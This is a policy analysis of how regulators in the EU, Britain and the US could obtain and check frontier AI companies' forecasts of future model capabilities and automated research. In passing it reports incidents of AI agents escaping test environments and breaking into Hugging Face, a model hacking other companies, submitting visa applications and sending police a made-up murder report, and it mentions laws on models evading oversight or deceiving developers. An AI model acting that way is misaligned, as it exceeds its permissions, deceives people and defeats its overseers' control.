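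The companies' public safety policies therefore may not reflect what the AI Office has. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the versions that three signatories had published by November 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 14, 2025) and the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 15) came out before the Commission published the final Code, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 22) came out after it. Even a policy written after the Code may be only the public summary of a longer document, so a company whose policy gives no date for the next tier may still have estimated one.

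The estimates may not be rigorous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against the level of assurance expected of other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still have scored only 54 per cent. These scores cover whole frameworks rather than timeline estimates, and a company that is poor at risk governance may still forecast well. But they suggest that officials shouldn't expect careful work unless they ask for it.

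The Code allows a company to give its estimate as an earliest date, a range of dates or a probability distribution, and whether an official could show the estimate to be wrong depends mostly on which form it takes. "We do not expect to pass our next cyber tier before July 2027" is easy to refute if the company passes the tier before then. A range such as "between 2027 and 2032" is unlikely to be wrong, but it gives little help to anyone planning defences. No single outcome would disprove a probability distribution, such as a 30 per cent chance of passing the tier by the end of 2027 and a 70 per cent chance by the end of 2029.

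The AI Office could learn whether the stated probabilities are reliable in far fewer years than a regulator that deals with a single developer, because it would receive more forecasts at once. If five signatories each gave estimates for four risks, it would have 20. However, these forecasts are not independent, since one improvement in training methods could lead all five companies to reach the next level of all four risks sooner. Companies may also base their estimates on a joint forecast and so share its errors. A joint forecast reveals less about any one company's plans and leaves less room for wishful thinking by one team, but it would make it harder to learn which company forecasts well.

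A more serious problem is that each company defines its own tiers. If one company's next cyber tier is a small step and another's is a very large one, estimates of 2027 and 2030 may describe the same expected progress. The company also normally decides whether its model has passed a tier, and it has a reason to delay that decision because a higher tier requires stronger safeguards. It also has a reason to estimate a late date, because under the Code a signatory that can foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable must take measures before going ahead. These problems would be smaller if the AI Office tested the models itself and compared the results with the companies' tiers.

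### What the Commission has been able to enforce

Providers' duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring them. Companies that were already training or planning a model with systemic risk for the EU market were supposed to notify the Commission by mid-August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

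During that first year, officials depended heavily on AI companies' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview but could not yet say whether it would get access. An Article 52 notice for a model like Mythos would have given officials a rough idea of how much compute went into it, but no warning that it could find thousands of software flaws.

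The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The EU had postponed other parts of the Act a few days earlier but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and order a company to withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with the $10,000 fine under the US Defense Production Act.

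So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first binding requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The reported topics cover companies' current and past practices rather than what they expect their next models to do.

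The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself rather than rely on companies' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of reporting by the German outlet Heise. Testing a company's current model could also help officials judge its forecast that, say, the next risk tier is three years away.

In early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. In one of them, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes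 com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She said formal investigations were a possible next step. If companies struggle to fully account for their models' past actions, officials should be cautious about the companies' estimates of what future models will do.

The value of the estimates also depends on whether anyone at the AI Office has time to study them. When the Code came out, its chairs warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety team of 100 people. The foresight unit would be well placed to compare the timeline estimates across companies and from year to year.

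The Commission could make the estimates more useful without a new law. It can request any information it needs to assess compliance with the duties for advanced models, so it could probably ask a signatory for the test results and assumptions behind an estimated date. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. That risk would do little to prevent honest mistakes in the estimates, but it could deter a company from hiding smaller models' scores that pointed to an earlier date.

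## Proposals for a filing before each training run

Several researchers have proposed a filing before each large training run, in which the developer would state how capable it expects that model to be. The EU's timeline estimates, by contrast, are not tied to a particular run. None of the researchers' proposals has become law.

### Belfield's list

The most detailed proposal is in a January 2025 paper by Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. The companies that made the Seoul commitments had promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training" and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they could not publish. Belfield proposes eight items that a company would have to share before training to keep both promises, and discusses who should see each one.

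| Item | What officials could do with it | Public or confidential? |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Reserve testers and help the company with security | Left open: rivals could change their release plans, but schools and job centres could prepare |
| Expected compute | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Left open: compute reveals much of the cost |
| Training data | Look for biological sequence data and protection against poisoned data | Left open: companies may have paid for exclusive data |
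| Expected capability and risk level | Prepare defences | Left open: rivals would learn how good the product may be |
| Monitoring during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Public, except for details that expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing clusters | Look for undeclared runs and know whom to question | Left open: reveals costs; governments only where publication would make an attack more likely |
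| Security measures | See where the company needs help | A public assurance that security is sufficient, with details for governments |
| Evaluators, their resources and their time | Judge how thorough the tests will be | Public, because companies usually publish this after training anyway |

Belfield does not settle who should see the dates, compute, data or expected capability. He says the benefits of publishing them must be weighed against the drawbacks. He also wants to compare these four items with one another, which only officials could do if companies keep them confidential.

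### A consistent filing and an inconsistent one

Suppose a company plans a 90-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 32 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. Its last two models used 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and solved 30 and 45 per cent of a fixed set of cybersecurity problems. The company expects the new model to solve 60 per cent, and would treat a score of 75 per cent as crossing its cyber threshold.

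An official could check the company's compute figure against the amount of training data. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter, and a common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on D tokens would then have D/20 parameters and need 6 × D × D/20 FLOP, or 0.3D². For 32 trillion tokens, that is about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is very close to the company's figure. The 90 days are plausible if the company has about 100,000 modern chips. The expected score is also plausible, because the last tenfold increase in compute added 15 points and this run is another tenfold increase.

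Suppose the company files the same dates and compute but reports only 5 trillion tokens and expects a score of 47 per cent. By the same rule of thumb, training on 5 trillion tokens would take 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of the stated total. The company also seems to be paying for ten times as much compute to gain two points.

The official would ask about both the small dataset and the forecast of 47 per cent. The company might reply that the dataset is small because most of the compute will go to reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts at problems and so needs less data collected in advance. But reinforcement learning tends to help most with problems whose answers a computer can check, including many in cybersecurity, so this reply would make the forecast harder to believe. The company might have a good answer to that too, such as that it is removing material about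 hacking from the training data. The official could then ask for evidence of the removal.

A real check would be harder because the official needs earlier scores on the same test, which a company filing for the first time may not have. Many developers also depart from the rule of thumb on purpose, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Belfield says only that the figures should have "some proportion to one another", so officials would have to decide how large a mismatch justifies a question. If they allow too little mismatch, they will spend much of their time questioning honest companies that use unusual methods. The check also covers only whether the figures are consistent, so a forecast can pass it and still be wrong.

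Belfield would also compare the filing with what actually happened, once after training and again at release. This should work especially well for the item on evaluators. If a company promised an outside group six weeks and gave it five days, an official could see the difference without understanding scaling. Belfield also hopes that companies would compete on such promises. One might commit to an uplift study, which resembles a randomized trial and measures how much a model helps people with a task, and others might match it.

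### Earlier designs

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a simpler filing in 2023. Under their voluntary UK pilot, a company would send the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report", ideally at least a month before training. The company would send fuller versions during training, before deployment, and after deployment. The first version could describe the model's intended uses, the benchmarks for tasks it should perform, the compute, the number and type of chips, and their location.

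Mulani and Whittlestone expect officials to forecast capabilities themselves from the compute figures, and do not explicitly ask for a predicted score. This gives a company less opportunity to bias the forecast, but officials don't benefit from what its researchers have learned from smaller models. The proposed team had only one policy manager and two experts.

Proponents of these reports argue that access to a finished model cannot replace them. A report can include results from tests that the government cannot run and facts that nobody could learn by using the model. These arguments still apply to Britain, which relies mainly on early access to models.

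*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to other companies and civil society as well as to governments. This would be useful for capability forecasts, because a rival's researchers may be better placed than any official to judge whether a forecast of 47 per cent is plausible. But companies would be especially reluctant to share their forecasts with competitors.

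### When a forecast decides the safeguards

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes attaching legal consequences to forecasts, whereas the designs above use them mainly to inform readers. A regulator would have to approve the largest AI projects twice, before large-scale training and again before deployment, much as regulators approve new drugs and aircraft. The safeguards required during training would depend on the model's projected capabilities.

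Developers have good reason to file forecasts before any test results exist, because a thief can steal a model that is still in training, and employees may already be using early versions of it. If a company improves its security only after the finished model passes a dangerous threshold, the model has already spent weeks or months with too little protection.

But forecasting errors have much worse consequences under an approval scheme. Suppose the company that forecasts 60 per cent, below its threshold of 75, trains a model that reaches 80. Under Belfield's proposal, officials have prepared for the wrong model and the company has to explain its error. Under an approval scheme, the company has also trained a dangerous model with safeguards meant for a weaker one. If it instead forecasts 80 per cent and the model reaches 60, it has paid for security it did not need and may have delayed the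 run to install it. The company therefore has a clear reason to forecast low.

The regulator would also need a rule for uncertain forecasts. Suppose extra security costs $50 million and would reliably prevent theft of the model, which otherwise has a one-in-ten chance of happening. A theft would do $5 billion of damage if the model has crossed the threshold and none otherwise. The expected loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected is then $500 million, so the security is worth buying once the chance that the model crosses the threshold exceeds 10 per cent. A regulator that required it only when crossing was more likely than not would act too late. But under a 10 per cent rule, a company could avoid the cost by lowering its estimate from 12 per cent to 8, and no single result could show that it had done so dishonestly.

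Testing during the run would reduce this problem. A regulator could require the company to test the model at set intervals and to strengthen its safeguards or pause if the results exceeded the forecast. The forecast would then determine only the starting level of protection, so a company would gain less from a low forecast. The EU's exemption procedure already works a little like this, since a company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind its exemption change substantially. Belfield's item on monitoring could be the basis for a similar duty.

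An approval scheme would require much more work from the regulator than a filing would. The regulator would have to accept or reject each forecast before an expensive run could begin, and a company with idle chips would have a strong reason to challenge a refusal. The regulator would need its own experts on scaling and probably a deadline for its decisions.

### Burden, secrecy and competition law

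Belfield answers the objection that filing would be burdensome by arguing that companies already hold the information. This is convincing for dates, compute and clusters. For expected capability, he relies partly on the Seoul commitments, which he thinks companies can fulfil only if they predict capability levels and risk thresholds. This argument is weaker, because a company may have only a rough internal guess that it would not want to endorse officially.

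Duplicate filings may be a bigger burden than any single filing. Mulani and Whittlestone chose a voluntary scheme with a single recipient partly because they feared mandatory or redundant requests would reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared. Companies now have to notify the European Commission of their largest models, so another government could save them work by accepting a copy of that notice and asking only for any information it lacks.

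The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Companies used to publish the compute and design of their large models, but Mulani and Whittlestone note that OpenAI withheld these details for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Belfield proposes that companies send governments any information too sensitive to publish. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest that officials and companies jointly write a protocol for how officials may use each piece of this information and which other departments may see it. The protocol would help prevent careless sharing, but not theft by a determined spy.

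Sharing forecasts can also raise a problem under competition law, because rivals that tell one another their release dates or spending plans may find it easier to avoid competing. Belfield argues that this should not be a concern if companies share the information with the public or with governments. He accepts that private exchanges between competitors may raise concerns, and suggests limiting them to what is necessary or routing them through a third party or a government process. Kolt and colleagues' proposal would need these safeguards more than the others because it includes reports to other developers.

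Belfield is probably right about confidential reports to governments. He may be too confident about publication, because companies can also use public announcements to signal to one another. The European Commission had this concern about container shipping lines that regularly announced planned price increases, and in 2016 the lines agreed to change the practice. An AI company that publishes the date of its next training run for safety reasons is in a much better legal position than a shipping line announcing higher prices, and would be safer still if a law required the announcement.

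### The British government's plans

While in opposition, Britain's Labour Party proposed something close to a filing before each training run. It wanted to require companies to tell the government when they planned AI systems above a certain level of capability, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. A company would have needed some forecast of the model's capability to know whether the requirement applied.

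Labour's ambitions were narrower in government. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in 2024 that a forthcoming bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, Tech Monitor reported. The agreements were still voluntary in the summer of 2026, according to a Reuters story by Sandle, and gave Britain's AI Security Institute access to models before deployment rather than before training. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from seeing frontier models, and the Institute had only recently resumed its tests when ministers announced the new plans in October.

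On October 12, 2026, the Chinese outlet Jiemian News relayed a report that Britain planned to make frontier AI companies submit safety reports and accept monitoring. The Cabinet Office's own announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was more tentative. None of its four main measures is a duty to forecast capabilities. The closest is a promise to consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, which concerns events that have already happened. Narayan, the AI minister, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told ITPro for *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package contained "no obligation on AI developers".

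A week later, on October 19, the government made a firmer proposal when it tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Commentators describe the amendment's reach differently. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could be covered because, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

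Miller's *Cyber security* describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reports of near misses would remain voluntary. Miller adds that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Smith and Miller are critics from opposite sides, and neither mentions a duty to forecast. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). At the end of the month the government was still only planning to pass the bill, IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported. By then Prime Minister Andy Burnham was calling for international guardrails that would include developers being "open about what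 they know", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That might cover a company's expectations for its next model, but Burnham's examples were risks and incidents.

Officials might be able to use the inspection power to obtain a company's internal forecasts if the power is as broad as Smith fears, but if Miller is right, they could ask for them only after an incident.

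## US laws and blueprints of 2025 and 2026: regular reports on automated research

Several American proposals of 2026 would have developers report how much of the work of building new AI models their existing models do. This automated research matters for forecasting capabilities because, if models begin to improve their successors quickly, a forecast based on the usual pace of progress may be far too low. Officials could check these reports more easily than a prediction, since the reports would describe the present, but officials would have to do the forecasting themselves. Existing state laws do not require even these reports.

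### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 applies in full to companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Besides publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

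These summaries cover possible future harm, but only from models the company already has. Suppose a company uses one model to write training code and expects to finish a much stronger one in July. Its April summary should cover any assessment of whether the first model might sabotage the code. The summary doesn't have to mention the second model, even if staff expect that model to do most of the company's research by autumn. The word "any" gives the company some room, since it has nothing to summarize if it hasn't made an assessment. But it can't easily avoid making one, because its published framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

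Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They add that neither law would have made OpenAI disclose that a model it was using internally had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. This is partly because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

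New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. Tam notes that Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could tell the state whether a company follows its own framework, whereas California's officials have to find this out themselves. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California does not ask companies for a capability forecast, and New York and Illinois do not appear to either.

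According to Fist and colleagues, SB 53's whistleblower protections could cover an employee who reasonably believes that automated research creates a catastrophic danger. Such an employee might show officials an internal forecast that the company had no duty to share.

Much also depends on how California applies the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. One choice is how little detail the Office of Emergency Services will accept in the internal-use summaries. A paragraph saying that the company assessed the risk and found it acceptable might satisfy the wording of the law, but the office would learn almost nothing from it about how quickly internal use is changing.

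### Quarterly filings on automated research

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a much more specific duty in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law. The law would set minimum safety standards, have government examiners check compliance, and require confidential reports on automated research. The reports are modeled on US securities law, which requires public companies to file a 10-Q report every quarter and an 8-K report after certain major events such as a bankruptcy, usually within four business days. AI developers would file similar reports on the automation of their research.

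The duty would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. At $2 per chip per hour, a 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would cost about $139 million, so a newcomer with no earlier spending would not be covered until about three weeks into training. The established frontier companies, which are the ones ARI has in mind, would always be covered.

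ARI treats automated research as one of five risk domains, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but gives only this one its own reports. It argues that automation could speed up progress in the other four until standards can't keep pace. It also argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so officials need to start collecting information early. Researchers disagree about whether progress will accelerate out of control or stall when AI improves AI, and the evidence is accumulating inside companies, which have reasons to keep it private.

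Each quarterly filing would cover four categories of activity. Congress would set the categories in law, and the regulator would decide the subcategories and measurement rules. The blueprint names only one category, "safety, evaluation, and oversight", which is also the only one for which companies would publish summaries. The burden of the other three is hard to judge because the blueprint doesn't name them.

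The blueprint is clearer about evidence. Companies would mainly report measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work. Suppose a company uses 40 million chip-hours on research in a quarter, and AI agents working autonomously use 5.2 million of them. The share is 13 per cent, and an examiner could compare it with the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips.

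Companies could add their own estimates, such as "researcher-equivalent hours", but only as a supplement. This seems right, because logs cannot show how long a person would have spent on work that an agent did. If an agent finishes a piece of code overnight, one manager may honestly estimate that a researcher would have needed 20 hours, and another may honestly estimate 80. A researcher might also never have written the code, because it was not worth 20 hours of anyone's time.

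Even the share of compute needs a definition of "autonomous". If a researcher approves an agent's plan in ten seconds and the agent then runs experiments for a week, a company that wants to report a low figure could call the work supervised. ARI partly addresses this by requiring companies to report human review as well. If agents make 50,000 code changes in a quarter and staff examine 1,000 of them, the company would report a review rate of 2 per cent. It would also have to report whether people can and do step in before the work goes into use, whether the volume of work still allows a substantive check, whether supervisors know enough to judge safety, and whether the review process gives people real control. The last three are partly matters of opinion, but a 2 per cent review rate would make a claim of close supervision hard to believe.

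Between quarterly filings, a company would have to report any material change in automation within four business days of discovering it, along with any safeguards the change has triggered. The blueprint does not define how large a change must be to count as material. Unless the regulator sets a figure, companies could reasonably disagree about whether a rise from 13 to 18 per cent qualifies.

ARI's blueprint would protect the filings with security controls and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Officials would publish only combined figures for the industry. If a filing looked odd, they could examine the developer's internal records or send in an accredited private examiner. The blueprint would penalize knowingly false statements, but it would not penalize anyone solely for a truthful disclosure.

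### From the filings to a forecast

The blueprint does not require companies to report what they expect to happen next. If a company expects its next model to double the autonomous share, it can wait to report the increase until it has happened. ARI borrows from securities law but leaves out the requirement that public companies discuss known trends that are likely to affect their results. The omission is consistent with the rest of the blueprint, which bases its safety standards on observed capabilities and conduct, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities".

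Officials could still forecast from a series of filings. Suppose a company reports an autonomous share of 5 per cent in the first quarter, 8 per cent in the second and 13 per cent in the third. The share has grown 2.6-fold in half a year. Growth at the same rate for another year would bring it to 13 × 2.6 × 2.6, or about 88 per cent. But a share can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth has to slow. An official could instead extrapolate the ratio of autonomous to other compute, which has risen about 2.84-fold, from 5:95 to 13:87. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the ratio to about 1.2 and the share to 55 per cent. Both curves fit the three filings well, but their forecasts for a year after the third filing differ by 33 percentage points.

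More filings, and filings from several companies that use the same definitions, would narrow the gap. This is the best argument for making the reports compulsory and uniform. A company could also help by giving its own estimate, since it knows whether it is about to give its agents a new kind of work, which an official could not see from past shares alone.

Predicting capabilities from the level of automation is harder. Fist and colleagues note that even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate, because experiments still need scarce compute and each further improvement may take more effort than the last. An official could correctly predict next year's autonomous share and still be badly wrong about what that year's models can do. The filings would be most useful as a warning that ordinary forecasts have become less reliable.

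In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI's framework would give the federal government a closer look at how AI is used to develop new models, as a White House task force was working out the government's relationship with developers. The proposal still emphasized what companies do now rather than what they expect.

### Anthropic's index as an example of a self-estimate

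Anthropic already publishes something like the supplementary estimates that ARI would allow. In September 2026 it estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic's use of its own models as raters is an obvious weakness, but the index still has some value. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, the index would have been about 10 per cent in February even if Claude led nothing. It was below 1 per cent, so a constant error of this kind can't explain most of the rise. The index could still mislead if a different model rated the later months and gave Claude more credit for the same work, or if staff changed how they recorded their work in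 a way that made Claude appear to lead more of it.

The level of the index is more doubtful than the trend, because the level depends on what "leads" means. If a researcher picked the question but Claude picked the experiments, reasonable people could disagree about who led the project. An outside examiner could test the ratings by having people rate 200 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing Claude's answers. If the true share were 26 per cent, the sample estimate would usually be within about six points of it. This test would cost little and would reveal a large bias, but it would not show whether the agreed definition was too loose.

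A company's measurements can also differ from those of outsiders. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest capabilities have improved faster since its Mythos models, whereas benchmarks from Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The two groups may be measuring different things, but an official who received only the company's figures would have no reason to suspect a disagreement.

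Controlled comparisons are easier to interpret than ratings. In one described by Fist and colleagues, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 per cent. Another laboratory could in principle repeat the comparison. However, two people are a very small comparison group, and success on one well-defined problem is weak evidence of how much of a company's research its models could take over.

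### OpenAI's plan and the case for voluntary disclosure

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, also proposes that developers measure automation and share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, the federal testing centre. It concentrates on recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates its own development. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements, using methods that CAISI had developed with companies, academics and security agencies. CAISI would then advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping pace.

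OpenAI and ARI agree that outsiders should check the figures, but OpenAI leaves far more to be settled later, naming no measure and setting no reporting schedule. This is somewhat justified, because OpenAI says policymakers lack reliable ways to measure self-improvement, and a law that required the wrong measure could be worse than a short delay. But the delay may not be short, because CAISI would have to design the methods, certify the assessors and run mandatory tests of the most capable models, and its current budget is $10 million. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million. ARI's proposed measure, share of compute, is crude, but companies could start reporting it much sooner.

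Fist and colleagues want to see more kinds of information than either blueprint specifies. Their list includes:

- scaling laws that link resources to capabilities, including for reinforcement learning
- the capability gap between a company's internal models and its public ones
- the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, and how often people intervene
- how a company divides its compute among kinds of training, other research and serving customers
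- changes in the number of human research staff

Scaling laws and the gap between internal and public models would help most with capability forecasts. Outsiders could use a scaling law to estimate what a larger training run might produce, and the gap would show them some of what is likely to reach the market next. A quarterly figure for autonomous compute doesn't provide either kind of information.

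Yet the Institute for Progress would leave these disclosures voluntary and reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and documents describing how a model should behave. Fist and colleagues want policies that have few downsides if automated research turns out to be harmless, and they worry about creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could later misuse. In most cases they also prefer publication to confidential filing, so that outside experts can make their own projections.

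Their argument about secrecy is hard to reconcile with this. They say that the major companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry-wide technical measures, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs its commercial concerns. If so, the case for requiring at least a few of the figures seems strong. A company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the numbers become embarrassing or start to attract regulation, and a series that ends there is of little use to forecasters. A narrow mandate would also be relatively easy to defend under the First Amendment, because a share of compute is a fact rather than an opinion.

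### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would create a federal version of California's internal-use summaries. As Fist and colleagues describe it, developers would periodically send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. They would also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. Like SB 53, these provisions concern models that already exist.

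The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require a report if an internal model "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI development, including in ways that could significantly shorten the time to more capable systems. Judging whether a model could shorten that time requires a forecast, but the ability itself must already have appeared, so a developer that only expected its next model to have it would not have to report anything. The bill would also require reports of attempts by a model to evade oversight and of unauthorized access to a model's weights, according to PYMNTS. The bill's sponsor, Representative Moran, called it an early-warning mechanism, which is a fair description if the danger comes some time after the first demonstration.

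*The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft, would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation and has a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate the development of AI models. If that means replacing those laws, officials would lose California's summaries unless Congress put something like them into federal law. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

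Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. It would also override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

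### Incident reports and the newest proposals

On October 10, 2026, the White House told AI companies to report cases of out-of-control agents to federal officials immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created six days earlier. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the task force's first action was prompted by visa applications that an Anthropic model had submitted during testing. TRT Haber also reported that, days before the demand, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models sent Philadelphia police a made-up murder report. The company had waited more than two months to tell the police.

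The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). But the legal force of the demand is doubtful, because a week later the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

The demand does not require companies to predict future capabilities, though a report of a fake visa application could help an official guess what a more capable agent might do. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said he wanted a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies so that the government is informed at each step. That could include expectations for the next model, but he did not ask for them. His recommendations are due on February 1, 2027, 120 days after the task force's creation.

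Clayton says his approach builds on the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. The companies promised controls to monitor their models during training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They also promised an internal team to run the controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that the committee evaluates the auditors' reports. A warning sign found during training could therefore reach the board without reaching a government official.

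A November 30 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive comes closer to requiring forecasts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), these include independent testing, evaluators embedded in companies, and mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. An assessment before training would have to rely on some expectation of what the model will be able to do. Its value to officials would depend on whether the company had to state that expectation precisely and send it to them.

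Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. US law did not require the company to tell officials about the original date or the delay, although the delay was much easier to describe accurately than the risks that prompted it.

Any new federal duty will probably have to wait for the next Congress, and the states may act first. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, though its form is unclear. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a joint committee to deal with automated research. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select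 committee on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

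## Checking a planned training run against chips, power and time

Planned compute is the easiest part of a capability forecast to check because a large training run leaves physical and commercial evidence. It occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months. The chips leave sales records, draw a lot of power and need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. An official who knows roughly how many chips a company has available, and for how long, can estimate how much compute it could use and compare that with the total it reports.

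### The calculation

The total depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

In the earlier example, 100,000 chips run for 90 days, and each achieves 40 per cent of its peak of 10^15 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It passes 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days.

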